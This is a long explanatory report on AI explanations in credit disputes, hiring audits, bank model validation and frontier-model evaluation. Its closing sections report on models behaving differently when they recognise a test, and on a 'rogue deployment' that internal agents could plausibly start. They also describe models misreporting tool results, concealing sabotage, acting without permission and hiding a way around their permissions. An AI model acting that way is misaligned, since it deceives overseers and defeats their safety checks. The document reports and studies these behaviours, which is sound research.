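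The judges did not settle CK's own dispute. That is the national court's job, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). More than five years after CK first won, the Vienna court still had to decide what the firm must tell her.

Newer EU laws also cover some decisions in which a model plays only a part. A revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). When a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, consumers can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

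The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or job applicants. People who believe such a decision has significantly harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it is unclear whether it was also postponed.

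In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, as the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says 'no'* notes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained how this applies to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau later warned lenders, PYMNTS reported, that its sample forms and checklists were not enough if they missed the real reasons. But it withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act is still law, so lenders must still give applicants reasons, but without the circular's guidance on how to do so when they can't easily explain a model.

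### Understanding, contesting and changing the result

An applicant might want to understand a refusal, contest it, or get a different result next time. Suppose a bank's file shows that an applicant owes $30,000, but she has repaid $12,000 of that and owes only $18,000. The model would have approved her with any debt up to $20,000.

| What she wants | Information that helps | In her case |
|---|---|---|
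| To understand the refusal | Feature attribution, put into plain words | Her debt counted against her more than her income did |
| To contest it | The data on file, and the model's answer with corrected data | The file says $30,000. With the correct $18,000, the model approves her |
| To get a loan next time | A counterfactual that changes only things she can change | She needs a debt of $20,000 or less |

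The counterfactual might also reveal the error, but only by luck. If the bank tells her that it would lend to someone with a debt of $20,000, she will see that she already qualifies. If it tells her to reduce her debt by $10,000, she may start saving without noticing the error. If it tells her that she needs $6,000 more income, she learns nothing about the debt on file.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. They conclude that the bank would do better to ask her to confirm her record, which would catch every such error that she can recognise.

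Recourse means changing a future decision, on the assumption that the original one was sound. A person who contests a decision assumes that something went wrong, and the organisation may not want her to find out what. Huang and Grote distinguish both from justifying the use of the model at all, which they regard as a job for experts.

Counterfactuals are the usual method for recourse, but they can be poor advice. They describe what an applicant would need to change but not how to change it, and they often ignore how one feature affects another. For instance, an applicant who changes jobs to earn $6,000 more may lose the long job tenure that counted in her favour. Recourse also puts the burden of change on the applicant, which is misleading if the bank should have approved her to begin with.

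When someone suspects discrimination, the useful counterfactual is usually one she can't act on. If she learns that she would have got an interview if she were white, she can't use that to get one next time, but she has strong grounds for a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that a single counterfactual therefore can't be expected to serve both purposes. They also argue that she should be able to use any counterfactual that holds, even if a smaller change would also have altered the decision. Otherwise, an employer could tell her only that she needed another year's experience.

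A thorough check for discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With *n* protected characteristics, each with one alternative value, there are 2*ⁿ* − 1 combinations to test, which is seven for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to build a case against a decision. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after poor results on personality tests. He needed to know that better results would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness explained the results and did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same explanation might have had no such evidence.

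This analysis is in some tension with the judgment in CK's case. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR's right to information about automated decisions is mainly meant to let people express their views and contest the decision. Yet the form of explanation the Court suggested is the one researchers mostly use for recourse. Someone like the applicant with the wrong debt on file would instead benefit from the GDPR's separate right to see her data, which the Court also confirmed.

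### Proving that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even a very strange-looking explanation usually doesn't imply that the decision is wrong.

Their argument starts from what the bank is trying to do. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with features *x* will repay, and let τ be the threshold that the probability must exceed for the bank to lend. Given those features, the bank should lend if *p*(*x*) > τ. But it doesn't know *p*, so it uses a model's estimate, *p̂*, and its record of the applicant, *x̃*, may contain errors. A refusal is mistaken if:

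*p̂*(*x̃*) ≤ τ but *p*(*x*) > τ

By this definition, the bank can be right to refuse someone who would have repaid, because it has accepted that some of its predictions will be wrong. The applicant has to show that the bank misjudged her by its own standard.

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant with an income of $40,000, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her at $40,100. It seems obvious that two people this similar should get the same decision. If so, the bank is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be approving people who earn $40,100 rather than rejecting her.

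LIME has a similar limitation. It might show a loan applicant that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If that makes no sense, the model's estimates are wrong for her application or ones like it, but correcting them might not change her result.

Anchors, another method, looks for conditions under which the model almost always makes the same decision. An applicant might learn that the model refuses nearly everyone in her kind of job, even those whose savings should qualify them. Again, this shows that the model is wrong about someone like her, but not necessarily about her.

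These results depend on the applicant's intuition being correct, and it may not be. For example, a bank can have a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, since the 17-year-old may be too young to sign a loan agreement.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three better kinds of evidence. The simplest is proof of an error in the applicant's data. If she can prove the correct values and the model approves her when it uses them, the bank can hardly object without doubting its own model. She needs to see her record and have the model rerun, but she doesn't need to know how the model works.

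The applicant could also offer relevant information that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such information is harder to use because the bank may have no model that takes it as an input. She then has to persuade someone that the contract makes her likely enough to repay.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. A bank makes many arbitrary choices when it trains a model, and different choices can produce models that are about as accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 70 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. In general:

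chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The 30% is the chance that a model chosen at random would approve her. It doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, all 70 models that refuse her are correct. The disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than it may seem, but it does show that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case.

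Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three. The case is strong for data errors and additional information, since people have a right to see their data and to express their point of view. It is more speculative for disagreement among models, because the bank would have to train models that it doesn't otherwise need.

The proof also covers less than the paper's title suggests. It applies to three explanation methods, though Freiesleben and colleagues expect others to have the same limitation, and it deliberately leaves out ethical objections. For example, if changing only an applicant's race would reverse the decision, she has grounds to contest it even if the model predicted her repayment correctly. Huang and Grote ask only whether the information is good enough to trigger a review, and an explanation that can't prove a mistake may still meet that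 lower standard.

### Legal experts and technical explanations

Lawyers might get more out of explanations than applicants do. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts whether several explanations of a model that refused credit met the GDPR's requirements. Nine of the about thirty experts contacted completed a questionnaire, and the researchers conducted six follow-up interviews.

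The model was trained on German credit data and was right 81.5% of the time. Every expert saw a SHAP chart of the features that mattered most across all applicants. Each also saw two of three explanations of a particular refusal: SHAP scores, a pair of counterfactuals, and a rule for the refusal paired with a rule that would have led to approval. They answered as if they were the bank's legal advisers.

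The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The Court of Justice approached the question in the same way.

Each expert considered two customers whom the model had labelled high-risk, one correctly and one by mistake. Their answers differed little between the two. This fits the argument that these methods don't reveal whether a decision was wrong, but nine people are too few to establish it, and only four answers concerned the rules. The researchers planned the study while the AI Act was still a draft, so the experts probably answered before the judgment in CK's case. They might have been more favourable to counterfactuals after it.

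### The FCA's experiment on credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, provides the best evidence on whether ordinary people can use explanations to spot mistakes. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they were applying for credit. Each participant saw five applications, with the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, and accepted or challenged each decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

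The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the researchers had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It correctly accepted one applicant and rejected another, but it wrongly rejected the other three. In one case, it used a debt-collection record that the applicant didn't have. In another, it relied entirely on debt collections and did not use the applicant's £180,000 income or low credit use. In the last, it left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

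The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, the source of each item, and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. A second group saw only the features the algorithm considered, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. A third group saw the same information as the second plus the sources and averages, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule.

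The table gives the comparison group's results, then the difference for each of the other groups in percentage points.

| | All data | Features used | Features, sources and averages | Same, plus decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Relied on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
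| Ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Average accuracy | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident in challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm were more confident but judged its decisions less accurately on average. This drop in accuracy came entirely from the two cases where the algorithm's reasoning was faulty. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who could see the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether it made sense. Those who saw only the data had to decide for themselves whether someone with that income and credit history deserved to be refused.

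The explanations did help participants understand which feature was most important. In the comparison group, 67% identified it, and the share was 16 to 18 percentage points higher among participants who saw how important each feature was. These participants were also more likely to consider the information sufficient. A bank that tested its explanations by asking customers whether they understood and liked them could easily choose one that made customers worse at spotting mistakes.

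By contrast, all four explanations worked well for errors in the data. More than nine in ten participants noticed the false debt-collection record, even when they knew nothing about how the algorithm used it. This supports Huang and Grote's advice to show applicants their records, but the task was easier than it would be in practice because participants had the correct details in front of them.

The experiment is less convincing about faulty reasoning. Participants could not verify errors in the reasoning, and a decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own predictions about missed payments. The algorithm was also wrong in three cases out of five, hopefully far more often than a real lender's would be. An explanation that makes people less likely to challenge a decision does more harm here than it would if most refusals were sound. The experiment also had no group that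 received no explanation. Belton and colleagues caution that the results may be specific to their design.

### From an explanation to an appeal

Clicking "challenge" in an experiment takes much less effort than appealing a real refusal. CK went through several courts to seek an explanation, which few people would do over a €10 phone contract. Participants in the FCA experiment judged imaginary applications, and State and colleagues asked lawyers about an imaginary bank. Neither study can show how many real applicants ask for an explanation or get a decision reversed.

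To find out, researchers would need lenders' records of refusals, requests for explanations, appeals and changed decisions. The number of requests alone wouldn't be enough, because a low number doesn't show that people don't care. The same is true of the single enquiry about a newsroom's recommender.

Huang and Grote suggest two ways to make explanations more useful to people who do want to appeal. One is to let them test their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could then have asked about his personality test, instead of relying on the employer to choose an explanation that might get it sued. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such access. The number of queries would have to be limited to protect the model and other people's data.

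A limited number of queries is little use to people who don't know what to ask. Behm knew he had bipolar disorder, but might not have realised that it was relevant to the test. Huang and Grote therefore also suggest caseworkers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who could help people choose their questions and recognise a useful answer. Caseworkers would probably help more than a better chart, but they would be expensive, and Huang and Grote don't say how much cost is acceptable. They would be most useful in complicated cases like Behm's. The applicant whose file shows $30,000 of debt only needs to see that figure and have someone correct it.

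## What do outside auditors and regulators examine?

An auditor or regulator can compare thousands of decisions, and so may be able to show discrimination without knowing how the model reached any of them. An applicant who suspects discrimination usually has only one refusal as evidence.

Auditors draw on four main kinds of evidence. Documents record who built a model, what data they used and how they tested it. Outcome statistics show how the model's decisions differed between groups. Test queries show how it responds to inputs the auditor chooses. Sometimes auditors also get explanations of why the model behaved as it did. *AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for continuous auditing, defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering specific questions. Its sample questions include who created a model and which measures they took against bias, both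 of which documents can answer.

Whether an auditor needs an explanation depends mostly on the standard she is applying. Counts are enough to check a standard about results, such as how many women an employer selects, but they may not be enough when the standard concerns the model's reasons or its behaviour in situations that haven't arisen yet.

### A hiring audit without explanations

Suppose an employer's software screens 100 men and 100 women, and selects 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The auditor divides one selection rate by the other:

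selection ratio = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6

Women got through at 60% of the men's rate. The auditor needed only four numbers to calculate this, and she did it without inspecting the software. She should still consider luck, because with groups this small, a 12-percentage-point gap would appear about one time in 20 even if the software gave men and women the same chance. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, she could rule out luck.

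New York City requires audits that rest on comparisons of this kind. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The research group Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

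A ratio of 0.6 doesn't show what caused the gap. The software might penalise career breaks, or the men who applied might have had more relevant experience. A ratio of 1 can mislead too. Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning.

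For example, the software might select 30 of the 100 women, the same rate as for men, but take 28 of them from the 50 women without a career break and only two from the 50 with one. The ratio of selection rates between the sexes would be 1, but between the two groups of women it would be 0.04 / 0.56, or about 0.07. An auditor could find this disparity from counts alone if the employer had recorded career breaks and she thought to compare the two groups. An explanation that gave career breaks a high score might lead her to make that comparison.

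In New York, though, problems often arise before anyone has to choose a method. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli concluded that the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular difficulty with employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a summary of the findings on the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

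Even published results may be hard to trust. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that nobody had a mechanism for verifying the information employers disclosed. Explaining the software better would not solve this problem or the problem of employers who disclose nothing. No auditor will ask how a tool works if the employer hasn't told anyone that it uses the tool.

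### Model validation in banks

Banking is the clearest case of explanations reaching a reviewer. In the 2020 study, risk analysts at organisation A's clients looked at Shapley values before a lending model went live. US banks have had official guidance on such reviews since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. The two agencies asked banks to validate their models by having people who did not build a model check whether it is sound and fit for its purpose.

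On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Validation under the new guidance covers conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To check the conceptual soundness of a lending model, a validator reviews how its developers chose the data, made their assumptions and tested the result. For models too complicated to check against a theory, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical. For example, the validator might use Shapley values to see whether higher debt raises the predicted risk, as it should.

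Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. If borrowers default independently, 80 defaults would be far too many to blame on chance, but defaults aren't independent in a recession. Ongoing monitoring repeats these checks as customers, products and markets change.

Explanations are therefore optional, and only the first of these checks involves them. They could still help a validator, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model turns down good applicants for a bad reason, the repayment records of accepted borrowers won't reveal it, but explanations of the refusals might. Relying on them is risky, though, as the data scientists who overlooked the spike at age 38 show.

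The agencies also want validators to provide "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A validator employed by the bank is less independent than an outsider, but can usually question the developers and examine the model itself. Banks also have internal audit departments, which generally check whether the validation was rigorous rather than repeat it, so internal auditors may never need to look at an explanation.

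Regulators can't criticise a bank just for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out their own controls for these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many AI concerns themselves.

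The change also removed some of the more explicit American guidance on explanations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, withdraws a booklet from the Comptroller's Handbook. Under that booklet, if a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, banks were meant to decide whether it was explainable enough for its purpose. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, so they may still write a replacement.

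Canada is moving towards more explicit requirements. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027.

| | United States, since April 2026 | Canada, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to risk |
| Role of explanations | One way to check a complicated model | Reviewers assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use |
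| AI | Generative and agentic AI excluded | AI and machine-learning methods included |
| Suppliers' models | Same principles, though the bank may not get the code or data | Same framework as models built in-house |

During the consultation, institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it throughout the final version. The Canadian rules still allow some models that nobody can explain well. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other controls to compensate or can justify using the model anyway.

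### What bank supervisors can learn from explanations

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. In the rest it was implicit, for instance in the expectation that senior managers understand a model well enough to challenge it.

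According to the paper, a customer wants a local explanation of her own result, whereas validators and regulators care more about how the model works across all customers. They can average the scores from local explanations, but positive and negative scores may cancel out. If job tenure raises the predicted risk by 0.2 for half of applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, its average Shapley value is zero, even though it affects every applicant's prediction.

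Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn supervisors that explanations can be unfaithful or unstable, or fail to hold for a wider population. Supervisors have no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Guidelines require the closest scrutiny for the riskiest models, and complexity is one source of risk. The paper notes that explainability therefore matters most under these rules for the models that lack it.

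One solution is to let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs significantly better than simpler ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require safeguards in return, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and an automatic way to stop the model in extreme conditions. The intensive-care staff who cared more about accurate alerts than accurate explanations took a similar view. Accepting less explainability for better performance is reasonable in fraud detection, where a bank soon learns about many of its mistakes. It is riskier in lending, because the bank would be judging performance without knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid.

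Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say supervisors will also have to train staff to understand the explanations banks submit. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a plan to work with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA on prototype explanation tools for supervisors. In August 2025, the project team wrote that supervisors had no common, practical guide for checking whether financial AI was explainable. Some supervisors may well have been examining explanations already, but this was evidently not yet routine.

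All these documents describe what reviewers should do. They don't show how often a bank's validator has rejected a model because of an explanation, or how often a regulator has asked to see one.

### How much of a frontier model auditors can see

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their auditors, often called evaluators, check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or whether it might deceive the people using it. They need to find out before anyone gets hurt, so they can't wait for outcome statistics and mostly rely on tests. How good those tests are depends on what the developer lets the evaluators do.

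Casper and colleagues reported in early 2024 that, as far as the public knew, developers had given external auditors little more than black-box access. White-box access would also let auditors study the model's weights and activations, and fine-tune it (train it further) to see whether harmful abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

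Their main argument is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *r* of prompts, an auditor who sends *n* random prompts will see it happen at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a failure affects one prompt in a million, an auditor who tests 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. She would need to test about three million for a 95% chance. A released model that answers 100 million prompts a day would fail this way about 100 times a day. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing prompts carefully, but only for failures they have thought of.

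Black-box access has other drawbacks. An auditor can't tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows what is in the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge how far to trust an audit that finds no problems.

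By 2026 the debate had shifted to what access different audits need. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
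|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The researchers match these levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On this reading, best practice is the lowest of the three, which a developer could easily use to its advantage. The match is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

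Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in 2025. Even full access to a model's activations might be of limited use in such a short period, because evaluators need time to build, debug and rerun their tests.

More access doesn't necessarily lead to an explanation. An evaluator with AL3 access might use it only to fine-tune the model and find out what it can do, without investigating why it behaves as it does. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, interpretability is one of several techniques that white-box access makes possible.

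### Models that recognise a test

The strongest argument for letting evaluators look inside a model is that it may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with o3, an OpenAI model that sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it might be under evaluation. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed this reasoning. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%, so a test that o3 recognised would make it look safer than it was.

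Reading the chain of thought can reveal this awareness only when the model writes it down. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its own model, Mythos Preview, which found written signs of awareness at a rate of 0.8% and unwritten signs, detected from the model's internals, at 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants external evaluators to have access to activations, as well as unedited chains of thought, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also proposes that external evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used.

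The two results support slightly different requests. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's written reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but it didn't require activations. The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's figures, which outsiders can't check without the access Apollo is requesting. Apollo also has a professional interest in better access because it evaluates models for AI companies before release. Parity is still a sensible proposal, since a developer that considers a test of internals necessary can hardly argue that outsiders don't need it.

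METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had unusually broad access, including to chains of thought, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could "plausibly" have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing about them, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so.

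Tests can show what a model is able to do, but assessing motive requires knowing why it acts. Of the evidence listed, a chain of thought comes closest to an explanation, but it may not match the computation behind the action, so "plausibly" seems the right word. The companies had no power to approve or reject the final report, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter calling on Congress to require such assessments. That protects METR's conclusions from editing, but readers still can't know what METR might have found with access to anything the companies withheld.

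### Why developers restrict access

A developer takes a risk when it lets outsiders examine a model. If someone copies the weights, no contract can get them back. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. Charnock and colleagues also worry that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff also have to supervise the examination, often just before a release.

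*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI, groups these risks into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, the paper rates how serious each risk is for each type of access, so that a developer can choose safeguards to suit the evaluation instead of refusing access. Google supported the project, and the ratings reflect expert judgement rather than a count of past leaks. The paper does not cover access by government regulators, who may have legal powers that private evaluators lack.

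Some safeguards would let an auditor study a model without being able to copy its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs her analysis indirectly. Developers could also use temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and logs of everything an evaluator opens. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably address most of the risk, but they acknowledge some privacy-preserving tools are still too slow or awkward to use reliably at scale. An auditor working through the developer's system also has to trust that it is running the right model.

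When Google lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for a hiring tool, since the selection ratio of 0.6 would be just as damning if the auditor had never seen the code, but it is much weaker for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

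### Who answers for a model and who can examine it

The organisation that has to account for a decision often can't examine the model behind it.

| Situation | Who must account for the model's use | Who can examine its internals |
|---|---|---|
| An employer buys a hiring tool | The employer | The supplier |
| A bank builds a lending model | The bank | The bank's developers and validators |
| A bank uses another company's language model | The bank | The supplier |
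| An AI company releases a frontier model | The AI company | The AI company and any outsiders it admits |

Reviewers get explanations most reliably when the bank has both the duty and the evidence. A bank that buys a model keeps the duty but may not get the code, the training data or an account of the method. Its validator is then in much the same position as an external auditor with AL1 access.

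Regulators have dealt with this in different ways, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show. SR 11-7 allowed American banks to rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank may consider a supplier's model fit for purpose only if the bank fully understands it. Taken literally, the UAE rule would exclude every large language model, because not even the companies that train them fully understand them. But a weaker rule gives suppliers little reason to disclose more, and a single bank may lack the bargaining power to make them.

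Documents can close part of the gap. The EU's code of practice, for example, includes a form on which developers record information about their models for others to use. But auditors also need evidence relevant to their questions. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) cites critiques of early audits under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. These critiques found that formal reports could be weak when nobody had properly specified the criteria or the tests. A report can also be wrong about a model even when it cites the model's activations. The paper examines audit reports that language models write with the help of internal evidence, and measures whether they rely on evidence from a different case.

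The developer of a frontier model has both the duty and the evidence, so the difficulty is getting an independent examination. Employees can examine the model for as long as the company allows, while an outsider may get a few days and a limited set of tools. Apollo's parity proposal would narrow that difference, but only for methods that the developer's own evaluators already use. If those evaluators never examine the model's activations, the proposal would not entitle an outsider to see them.

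## Who uses interpretability inside AI companies, and is that oversight?

Few outsiders can examine a frontier model's activations, so most people who do probably work for the company that trained it. Anthropic describes some of this work in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models' abilities, faults and safety tests. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that it "experimented" with three interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour: sparse-autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles.

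According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of neural networks by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

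### What the tools can show

A model might use a calculator that returns 14, then tell the user that the calculator returned 12. Anthropic investigated this kind of misreporting, among other behaviours, in Opus 4.6. Anyone with the transcript can see that the report is false, but the transcript doesn't show where the 12 came from.

A researcher could first use a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active as the model wrote "12". An attribution graph also traces how features influenced one another and the output. It might show that the 12 came from the model's own earlier working and that the calculator's result had little effect. An activation oracle is a second language model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activations. The researcher could ask it where the 12 came from and get a reply in plain English.

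All three can mislead her. A feature's label is a guess, usually based on the texts that activate the feature most. An attribution graph covers only part of the computation. An activation oracle, like any other language model, can give a fluent but wrong answer. So she needs to test the explanation, for example by suppressing the features that seem to represent the 12 and running the model again. If it still writes "12", her explanation was wrong or incomplete.

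### Did the model pass because it recognised the test?

One of Anthropic's investigations of Opus 4.6 examined test awareness, the problem seen earlier in OpenAI's o3, which behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic's approach was to inhibit the model's internal representation of being tested and then repeat the tests. The usual way to do this starts with a direction *v* in the activations that represents "this is a test". Researchers can estimate *v* by averaging the activations on prompts that look like tests and subtracting the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. If *h* is the model's activations at some layer and *v* has length 1, they replace *h* with:

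*h*′ = *h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*

With α = 1, this removes everything the activations contain in that direction. A smaller α removes part of it.

Anthropic repeated several kinds of test on the altered model, including its automated behavioural audit, tests for deception and flattery, and a test of biology knowledge. If a model misbehaves more after being altered, its awareness of being tested may previously have limited its misbehaviour.

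There could be other reasons, though. Test prompts tend to describe more dangerous situations than ordinary prompts do, so *v* may partly represent danger, and a model that can't represent danger will be less careful. Removing *v* may also damage the model. Researchers can check for damage by removing a random direction of the same size and seeing whether behaviour gets worse by as much. They can also give the model a knowledge test. If the score collapses, removing *v* has probably damaged the model, and if it rises, the model may have been holding back.

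The investigation apparently had no effect on the release. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as rarely as its predecessor. The model was better at concealing sabotage and more likely to take risky actions without permission, but the company decided neither change was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

The experiments didn't resolve the question for outsiders either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened the assessment.

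Anthropic used interpretability more widely on its next major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes analyses of the model's internals that cover destructive actions, test awareness and two cases of covering up wrongdoing. In one, the model hid a way around its permissions, and in the other it hid that it had seen the correct answer.

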